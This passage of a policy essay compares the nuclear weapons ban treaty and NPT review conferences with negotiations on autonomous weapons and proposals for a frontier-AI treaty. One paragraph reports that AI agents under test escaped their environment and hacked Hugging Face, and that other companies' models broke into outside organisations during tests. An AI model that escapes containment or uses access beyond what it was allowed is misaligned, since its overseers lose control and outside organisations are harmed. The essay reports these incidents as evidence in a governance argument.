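| 2026 | A statement that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons | The United States and Iran | The final draft mentioned the treaty, over French resistance |

None of the states at the centre of these disputes has joined the ban. The 2015 dispute stemmed from a promise made when the parties extended the NPT in 1995, and the other two stemmed from wars.

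In 2022 Russia objected to two paragraphs about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in the NPT Review Conference's draft text (Arms Control Association, *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review*, 2022). One expressed "grave concern" about military activity near the plant and Ukraine's loss of control over it. The conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, indicated that only one country had objected to his text (Kobayashi, *After isolated Russia upends consensus, NPT Review Conference ends in failure*, 2022). Russia replied that many other delegations had objections too.

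Many of the ban's members disliked the draft, but they had not tried to stop it. In the closing minutes, Mexico read out a joint statement from them complaining that the draft "falls dramatically short of advancing nuclear disarmament". The Disarmament and Security Centre, a New Zealand peace group, records that the draft's weak wording had already disappointed many states. If Zlauvinen's account is right, the ban's members were ready to let a text they disliked go through, which is the kind of compromise critics feared they would no longer make.

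The cause of the failure in 2026 was less clear. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence about Iran. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities, according to diplomats quoted anonymously in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have put the text to the conference and made one of them object in public, but he chose not to. He said afterwards that no state had blocked consensus because there had been no consensus to block. He called the sentence about Iran "a very important reason" for the failure but said that other parts of the text had also caused difficulties. Another dispute might therefore have stopped the document even if the United States and Iran had settled theirs.

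The American delegate said that his government had been "prepared to join" a consensus on the final draft (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026)), which mentioned the ban. The United States was evidently willing to accept an NPT document that acknowledged the ban treaty's existence, six years after urging countries to withdraw their ratifications.

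### How the drafts mentioned the ban

The draft final document of the 2022 NPT review conference gave the ban one of the 187 paragraphs reviewing the NPT's operation. In it, the conference "acknowledges" that the ban was adopted in 2017 and notes when it opened for signature, when it entered into force and when its members first met. The paragraph did not welcome the ban or connect it with Article VI, but it also did not say that the ban harmed the NPT. France, Britain and the United States did not block the paragraph.

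Two years later, the chair of a preparatory meeting in Geneva revised his summary to record that some states did not consider the ban an "effective measure" for promoting disarmament. The phrase comes from Article VI of the NPT, so they were in effect denying that the ban carries out the NPT. Egypt objected that the previous year's summary had avoided such language for the sake of consensus. The chair then issued the summary as his own paper, the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), with a warning that nobody had agreed to its wording.

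In 2026 a factual reference to the ban again survived into the final draft, but only barely, according to Rauf. He says that France resisted even the most neutral mention and was the ban's most aggressive critic among the five nuclear-weapon states. Rauf supports the ban, and other accounts do not identify who objected, so the evidence for France's role is largely his word. The ban did not dominate the conference. IPS (2026), a news agency, reported that delegates repeatedly praised the NPT as a cornerstone but rarely acknowledged the ban or the test-ban treaty.

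Viet cut much more from the rest of the 2026 text. Over four revisions he took out references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of governments that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, and the idea of a successor to New START. He also removed a principle from the 2022 draft, that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. To make agreement easier, he dropped whole paragraphs, including those on North Korea and nuclear sharing.

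He would probably have removed the mention of the ban as well if it had been a serious obstacle. The line was so bland that its opponents may have had little reason to object. Even so, the nuclear-weapon states found it harder in 2026 to accept traditional disarmament commitments, some of them agreed decades before the ban, than to acknowledge that the ban existed.

Some of the ban's subjects also reached the NPT drafts. The 2022 draft welcomed growing attention to people harmed by nuclear use and testing, and to cleaning up the affected land. The 2026 draft still mentioned both, but in weaker language. This supports Hajnoczi's view that the two treaties can complement each other, at least on subjects that do not threaten anyone's arsenal.

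### Where the ban's ideas caused friction

At the 2022 NPT conference, France, Britain and the United States wanted the parties to condemn "irresponsible rhetoric" like Russia's but not threats that "serve defensive purposes". Austria, Costa Rica and Ireland, all parties to the ban, insisted that every nuclear threat was unacceptable. In *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, the Arms Control Association describes the compromise, a promise by the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from "any inflammatory rhetoric" about using nuclear weapons. The ban's members made the negotiation harder, but they accepted a result well short of their position.

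The parties handled extended deterrence less well in 2026. A paragraph in an early draft noted that states were discussing nuclear sharing and encouraged them to continue. The United States asked to delete the paragraph's first sentence, and the Netherlands and Italy wanted the whole paragraph removed. The Dutch delegate said that extended deterrence was vital to his country's security, even more so since February 2022, and that the text ignored its role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Egypt, speaking for Arab states, thought the paragraph was a good start to a conversation. Viet eventually deleted the paragraph.

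The ban treaty may not have caused this dispute, although the dispute looks like the polarisation the critics predicted, with a former go-between defending its nuclear protection against most of the non-nuclear world. The non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, had been objecting to nuclear sharing at NPT meetings since well before 2017, and the Dutch delegate dated his country's greater reliance on deterrence to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

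### What votes can show

A good test of polarisation would compare how states voted and spoke before and after 2017, but neither camp seems to have based its case on a systematic comparison. Two series of UN votes offer a rough substitute.

In October 2016, 123 states voted to negotiate a ban and 38 voted against. The General Assembly's annual resolutions supporting the finished treaty passed by 126 to 41 in December 2018 and 128 to 42 in December 2021. Each camp was almost the same size before the treaty was drafted as after it entered into force. This supports the view that the division predates the treaty, although a critic could say that the campaign for a ban had already created the division by 2016. The totals also do not measure how bitter the division had become.

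Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament is a better test of whether governments could still find common ground, because Japan writes it to attract both camps. In the Assembly's First Committee, support fell from 167 votes in 2016 to 144 in 2017, just after states had adopted the ban. Japan's 2017 text omitted the new treaty and softened some established disarmament language, and several of the ban's supporters abstained. In 2018 Japan restored some of the older commitments, and support recovered to 160, although the United States now abstained. The ban probably made governments more sensitive to what Japan left out, but most of the lost supporters returned when Japan strengthened the language on commitments that predated the ban.

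### A deeper loss of trust

Critics of the ban can accept all of this and still say that the disputes over Iran and Ukraine were only the immediate causes of failure. When most governments at a conference badly want a result, they can put great pressure on one or two holdouts. If the ban has made its members care less about the result, it could contribute to failure even if no one mentions it.

There is some evidence of such indifference. Elbahtimy writes that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts, and that by the last day in 2026 many of the NPT's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether the conference adopted the text. Rauf likewise treats the dispute over Iran as a trigger rather than the real cause.

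But both attribute the disappointment mainly to changes to the disarmament text. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states, which it accuses of intimidating other governments into accepting weaker language.

The ban does not seem to be the main source of the indifference, because its members do not appear more disillusioned with the NPT than other non-nuclear states. In 2024, Ireland, Brazil and Egypt made much the same complaint, that the chair had weakened the disarmament section of his summary to suit the nuclear-weapon states. Ireland belongs to the ban, Brazil has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt has done neither. Canada, a NATO member that voted against negotiating the ban, called on the nuclear-weapon states in 2026 to "honour their word".

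The ban may still have made compromise somewhat harder, particularly for American allies that used to mediate between the nuclear powers and the states pressing for disarmament. That effect is difficult to separate from that of Russia's war in Ukraine, and the evidence for it is thin compared with the evidence of broken disarmament promises. A more immediate danger to the NPT is that Iran might leave after being attacked by the United States, which is a party to the NPT, and Israel, a nuclear-armed state that never joined.

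## Will autonomous weapons follow the same route?

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons face much the same choice as supporters of the nuclear ban did in 2015. They can stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where the main military powers take part and any one of them can block a decision, or negotiate by vote elsewhere, probably without some of those powers. In November 2026 they agreed to continue working in the CCW for two more years, with no promise of a treaty.

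### The weapons and the proposed rules

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by comparing sensor data with a stored profile. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone that a pilot steers to its target is not autonomous in this sense. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1980s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an order. But AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

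The law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, but its rules on distinction and proportionality are hard to follow when the attacker has not seen the target. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for an unlawful killing that nobody specifically ordered.

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably. A working paper by the ICRC (2026) also recommends prohibiting those designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants similar prohibitions and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

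### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, which add a separate, optional protocol for each type of weapon. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

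The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. He called the agreed elements "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The adopted text includes a working definition of autonomous weapons, which had long eluded the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told delegates before the adoption that the final wording depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it to do. If a commander picks out a particular column of tanks and decides when to attack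 it, a weapon that carries out the order falls outside the definition. A weapon sent to attack any tank it finds in an area falls within the definition, because the system determines which tanks to hit.

The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the fullest account of the other elements. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. Responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine.

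Delegations made concessions to reach consensus. Brazil and Ireland regretted the loss of earlier wording on reliability, predictability and traceability, and the Red Cross said that a prohibition on unpredictable weapons had been dropped despite broad support. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. Much of the remaining text restates existing law. In return, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel accepted a common description of the weapons, which any future limit would need.

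### Where the military powers stand

All five of these states want to keep the subject in the CCW, but they differ on what the CCW should produce. Russia told the United Nations meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep humans in control.

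The United States praised the elements and asked for several more years of expert work. In a paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued for a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratifications. It also said that nobody had shown new legal limits were necessary. Easier revision is a reasonable aim, since detailed rules on software could soon be out of date, but a government can also abandon a non-binding rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

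India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against "stigmatization of emerging technologies". The nuclear ban's strategists had hoped to stigmatize nuclear weapons. China said little in September beyond supporting further rules made by consensus. In 2022 it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of any recommendation.

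Resistance extends beyond these five. Türkiye, a NATO member and major drone exporter, joined the consensus but stated for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly's First Committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The table's figures come from the United Nations for 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* for 2024 and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* for 2025, and 日本時事新聞 for 2026.

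| Year | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the UN Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations among the CCW's parties |

These are committee votes. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

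The most important change has been in the US vote. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but on 29 October 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). China abstained. India, which had voted no in 2023, was not among the five opponents. The American shift extends beyond autonomous weapons. In 2025 the United States opposed a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. It said the text risked being a first step towards "global governance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

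These resolutions have drawn much wider support than the nuclear mandate, which received 123 votes in October 2016, but the comparison makes the autonomous weapons campaign look stronger than it is. In 2016 governments voted to convene a conference that could go ahead without the nuclear powers, whereas in 2026 they called on the CCW's parties to negotiate, which left the United States and Russia able to block an agreement.

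By August 2026, more than 70 governments had said they would negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and 66 of them were CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The campaign counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in principle. The gap suggests that many governments favour a treaty but have not committed to writing one soon.

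### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument" (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, was the last realistic chance even to start negotiations by that deadline. 日本時事新聞 compares the result with the several proposals before delegates.

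| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
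| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. The experts must also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Procedural disputes prevented the parties from adopting an agenda or rules of procedure, and from formally reviewing how the existing protocols were working.

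*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who used to lead ICAN and now runs another advocacy group, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026).

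Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes further than the last one, because the experts will now write an instrument instead of listing what it might contain. But they must agree by consensus on both the text and whether it should be binding, so a government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still block a protocol in 2028.

### Whether to leave the CCW

The argument for keeping negotiations in the current forum is that major powers would be missing from talks elsewhere. Singapore, the only state to abstain on the nuclear ban in 2017, told the September meeting that many see a binding instrument as the "gold standard", but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities did not join. South Korea and Japan also stressed the participation of the major powers. 日本時事新聞 describes Japan's concern that a protocol without China, Russia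 and North Korea would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

Even South Africa, which had helped lead the nuclear ban, cautioned against moving autonomous weapons outside the CCW because separate forums could deepen divisions. Like Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, it wanted a negotiating mandate within the convention. Brazil called the CCW the best path but warned that a treaty could not wait indefinitely.

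One precedent supports patience with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. But few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, while many now see autonomy as the future of warfare.

Campaigners are more willing to leave the consensus-based talks. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus to block progress. Stop Killer Robots says that starting negotiations matters more than where they take place, and that willing states should go ahead if others refuse. After the November conference, the Red Cross told governments that they "must find a way" to hold the negotiations that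 163 states had called for, but it did not name a forum.

Supporters could also try to use the convention itself to get around the deadlock. Article 8 of the CCW lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority of parties agrees, currently 65, the UN must convene a conference open to every country. Panama suggested exploring this route in September. The 66 parties already willing to negotiate would be just enough if they all accepted this procedure. But Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and claim a veto. A conference convened by the General Assembly under its own voting rules would avoid that problem.

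The nuclear ban rarely comes up in this argument, although many of the same people are involved. Elizabeth Minor, who argued in 2015 for closing the legal gap on nuclear weapons, is now head of policy at Stop Killer Robots. Its August 2026 briefing does not mention the ban, and no state cited it in the September debate on autonomous weapons. The comparison would probably do more harm than good, because supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons need the support of governments that reject the nuclear treaty. Of the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation, five belong to the ban and a sixth, Brazil, has signed it, but the seventh, Belgium, hosts American nuclear bombs.

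### Why the outcome could differ

As Belgium's role suggests, NATO members are less united against a treaty on autonomous weapons than they were against a nuclear ban. Nearly all of them voted against negotiating the nuclear ban, whereas Norway wants negotiations on autonomous weapons and France has said it could accept them. A government can therefore support a treaty without appearing to break with the alliance. A treaty that kept this support would include countries with advanced arms industries, even if the United States stayed out.

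The two-tier approach helps explain this. A nuclear-armed state cannot join the nuclear ban and keep any of its warheads. Under the proposed rules, a state could keep autonomous weapons that defend ships or attack tanks while giving up those that target people. That leaves something to bargain over, so it makes more sense to include the military powers in the talks. Including them also lets them weaken the rules, as the deletions in September showed.

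Timing also favours regulation, though less every year, because governments have not spent decades building their defence around autonomous weapons, as they have with nuclear deterrence. CNA reports that activists say autonomous drones have already struck targets in some conflicts but are not yet in wide use. Once armies depend on these weapons, governments will have to give up much more to accept a ban.

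Many more countries can make autonomous weapons than can build a nuclear bomb, and the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could acquire them. A treaty among willing states would therefore restrain some countries that might otherwise build or export them, whereas members of the nuclear ban had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. But each member would also have more potential enemies outside the treaty. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for warheads, which are physical objects, because a software update may be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

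These differences make a partial treaty on autonomous weapons more useful than a partial nuclear ban, if many of the states that make autonomous weapons join. The need to include those states is also a reason not to leave the CCW for now, since Norway, South Africa and Brazil want to negotiate there and have just obtained a new mandate. They will find it much harder to defend another extension if the group of experts recommends only voluntary guidelines in its 2028 report or cannot agree on a report.

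## What could an AI treaty achieve without the leading AI states?

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of twenty countries and the European Union called for international oversight of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Norway, which hosted the first humanitarian conference on nuclear weapons in 2013, launched the appeal with Finland. The leaders warned that these models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

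They asked companies to test their models before release and open them to independent evaluators, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked governments to agree on common standards and tell one another about serious incidents. They also asked UN members to look into creating a body to write standards, help check that they are followed and call governments together once AI systems pass agreed levels of capability. The appeal creates no legal obligations and does not openly ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted. The United States and China did not sign it.

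The two leading AI states are absent, as the nuclear powers were in 2017, but the supporters are a different group. Australia, Canada and Germany rely on American nuclear weapons and have stayed out of the ban treaty, while South Africa and Kazakhstan belong to it. All five signed the appeal, so governments that disagree about nuclear deterrence can agree that AI needs rules. How much effect those rules would have without the two leading AI states depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

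### How advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons

| Condition | Nuclear weapons in 2017 | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a treaty would prohibit | A weapon with no civilian use | Building general-purpose systems above a chosen limit, though such systems have many civilian uses |
| Who holds it | Nine governments | Private companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| What outsiders can withhold | Bases, ports, help with nuclear planning, some uranium and investment | Customers, data-centre sites, parts of the chip supply chain, investment and, to a small extent, researchers |
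| Agreed evidence of harm | Two destroyed cities and the victims of testing | Break-ins by AI systems during tests; experts disagree about catastrophe |
| Verification | Inspectors can track nuclear material but cannot yet confirm a warhead without learning its design | Inspectors could probably monitor large groups of chips, but nobody has built the system; research is much harder to check |
| Older regime that a new treaty could damage | The NPT, with 191 parties and decades of inspections | No comparable treaty, but a new US–China dialogue |

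The 2017 conference did not define a nuclear weapon and had no need to, but an AI treaty would have to define the systems it covers, because the same kind of system can write software, tutor children or help an attacker break into a bank. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposals limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. More computation tends to produce a more capable model. It also requires physical chips, which governments can count and refuse to supply. But the proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, and any limit would have to fall over time because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation.

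Private companies build AI systems, so a treaty would work only through the governments that regulate those companies. States without leading AI companies have more influence over AI than they had over nuclear weapons, because AI companies want customers everywhere and depend on foreign suppliers. A missile manufacturer sells to its own government and can survive a foreign boycott. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. The Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the nuclear ban, could therefore probably do more to slow frontier AI than any party to the ban could do to slow a nuclear programme. However, ASML uses American components, which Washington could withhold in retaliation.

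Campaigners for the nuclear ban could start from the undisputed effects of nuclear weapons, while the evidence about AI is newer and more mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI said AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. A UN scientific panel said the Hugging Face breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

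These incidents show that companies can lose control of their systems, but not that this could cause human extinction, which many supporters of a treaty fear. Supporters have to rely on arguments and forecasts to make that case. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower. An AI version of the Oslo conference would have to spend much of its time debating whether the danger is real.

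Alexander Kmentt's argument about the bystanders to a nuclear war, which comes from the humanitarian initiative, does apply to AI. If advanced AI endangers everyone, countries with no AI industry have an interest in how others control it. That gives them a good reason to demand a say, but the same interest gave non-nuclear states no power over the arsenals.

Verification looks somewhat more promising, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Judging whether a finished model is dangerous is harder. Scholefield and her co-authors report that researchers do not yet know how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests, and that Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty could therefore limit how much computation a company uses more easily than how dangerous its product is.

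### Negotiating while the technology changes

Nuclear weapons changed little while diplomats negotiated the ban, but AI could change a great deal during a negotiation of the same length. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the work. The table applies that rate to the history of the ban treaty.

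| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mandate to adopted text | 6.5 | 1.6 | About 3 times |
| Oslo conference to adopted text | 52 | 13 | About 8,200 times |
| Oslo conference to entry into force | 94 | 23.5 | About 12 million times |

If AI systems can do one-hour tasks when the first conference meets, and task length doubles every four months, they could do tasks of about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, by the time delegates adopt a treaty. By entry into force, the figure would be almost six thousand working years, which has no practical meaning. This is an illustration and not a forecast, since the trend may slow down or stop. If task length doubled every year instead, it would grow about twentyfold by adoption and about 230-fold by entry into force. Even then, the treaty would apply to very different systems from those the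 delegates first discussed.

Drafting was the quickest stage, with the conference producing a text less than seven months after the General Assembly gave its mandate. Building support had taken almost four years before that, and collecting the fifty ratifications needed for entry into force took more than three years afterwards. States negotiating an AI treaty could shorten the last stage by requiring fewer ratifications or by applying the treaty provisionally, which international law allows. They could not count on drafting it as fast, because talks with the United States and China about inspecting data centres would be much slower than talks among states with no arsenals to protect.

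A fixed limit would also go out of date, and amending a treaty usually requires another round of ratifications. The members would need a body that could lower the limit without new ratifications. Some researchers have suggested revising computing thresholds every couple of months.

### A draft from 2023

An early draft treaty shows that the choice of model was unsettled. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with Akash Wasil, proposed a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". The proposed treaty's name echoes the nuclear ban's, but its stated models are the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another AI treaty blueprint from 2023.

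The draft's central article reads like a ban. Members would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. They would regulate systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit. Elsewhere the draft obliges members to "pursue in good faith negotiations on effective measures" to end an AI arms race, wording taken almost directly from Article VI of the NPT. Members would also negotiate in good faith to create an inspection agency, so the draft leaves inspection, the hardest part, for later, as the nuclear ban does.

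The draft AI treaty would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. Any two states, such as Malta and Uruguay, could therefore bring it into force, whereas the nuclear ban needed fifty and the nuclear test ban still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it specifically requires. Such a low threshold avoids delay and vetoes, but entry into force would be very little evidence that the treaty mattered. Under the draft, members would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response.

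### A prohibition among states without frontier AI

States with no frontier AI companies could copy the nuclear ban. They would promise not to build the most powerful systems or help others build them, and they could finish the treaty without permission from the United States or China.

The promise would add more to existing law than the nuclear ban did. The ban's members had already agreed in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, but no treaty stops Brazil or Kazakhstan from training a superintelligent system, or from letting a foreign company do it there. A prohibition would close some of the places companies might move to if their own governments imposed limits. It could also affect companies before then. Kazakhstan's government has signed an investment deal worth up to 10 billion dollars, involving the chip company Nvidia, for what it calls a data centre valley, according to Business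 Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. If enough governments refused to host training above the limit, as members of the nuclear ban refuse to host warheads, companies would have fewer sites to choose from. This is an inference from the nuclear treaty, and the refusals would matter only while companies were short of sites or electricity at home.

If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, the leading companies could carry on there. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumed that China and all NATO members had joined an agreement, but still worried that a country outside it might catch up and that members would then want to leave quickly. He therefore recommended a notice period of only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The nuclear ban requires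 twelve months. In a treaty without the leading states, the non-members would be ahead from the first day, so any country that hoped to compete in AI would have a reason not to join.

Members would also give up something useful, since many people already depend on AI in a way that civilians do not depend on nuclear weapons. The 2023 draft would ban using a system above its limit on training computation, as well as building one. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times the permitted amount to train. A government that ratified the draft today would have to forbid its citizens to use this free model, while people in non-member countries could continue using it.

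The treaty could avoid this by prohibiting only the building of such systems. Its members would then resemble umbrella states, relying on systems they had promised not to build. They would find it hard to stigmatise companies whose products they were buying, so this design would probably do the least of the three to slow frontier AI.

### A coalition of middle powers

A group of middle-sized economies could instead use trade to make staying outside a treaty expensive. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a mild version in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should require AI companies to test models before release and accept independent audits in return for access to their combined markets. The governments would also share testing facilities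 and agree on limits for frontier AI, with a summit in Geneva in June 2027 as a target.

A harsher version would be a binding treaty against superintelligence. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions and eventually an embargo. At the extreme, they would treat such research as a threat that justifies force in self-defence.

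Both versions are attractive because they offer a material reason to join, which the nuclear ban lacked. A state that stays out of the nuclear ban loses some reputation at most. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some freedom of action. The 1987 Montreal Protocol is also a good precedent. It restricted trade with non-members in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined. But the United States had helped to lead those negotiations, so a coalition that started without either leading AI state would be attempting something harder.

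The mild version may not need a treaty. European law already places extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the September appeal, saying that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already hold them liable under existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that enforcement could start sooner, but it depends on governments being willing to punish companies whose products they want.

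That willingness is the main problem with the design. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent on the great powers and expects AI to deepen that dependence. A country that closed its market to American AI would hurt its own businesses as well as the American companies.

Washington and Beijing are also organising the same countries into rival groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has said that it will not trust a Pax Silica member that is also seriously involved in initiatives promoting "a competing vision". It was referring to the Chinese organisation, but it could take the same position on a coalition that restricted American companies. In 2016 the United States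 pressed NATO allies to vote against negotiating the nuclear ban, and nearly all of them did, though most needed little persuading. Many of the middle powers with the most economic weight are American allies, so the nuclear case suggests that the members the coalition most needed would be the most exposed to American pressure.

Kazakhstan has joined both groups and signed the September appeal, and it is a party to the nuclear ban. "Everyone is hedging," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat quoted by Business Standard. A government in that position may well sign a statement, but it seems unlikely to join an embargo against either side.

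The conditions for the treaty to take effect could also be hard to meet. Suppose its members needed to have a fifth of the world's output and a fifth of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain and Canada would easily meet the output threshold but have only about 8 per cent of the world's population. The coalition would also need India, which did not sign the September appeal, or many other large countries.

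Trade restrictions would also miss many Chinese systems, because they could not take back models that people have already copied. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express.

The mild version could still improve safety practice, though it would not limit what companies build. Companies that want European or Indian customers may accept audits to reach them, and may find it cheaper to test every model the same way than to keep a separate standard for each market. The harsher version is much more ambitious, but it would set a group of mostly non-nuclear states against two nuclear powers that can retaliate with tariffs, chip restrictions and much else. A threat of force from such a coalition would not be credible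 and could be dangerous.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

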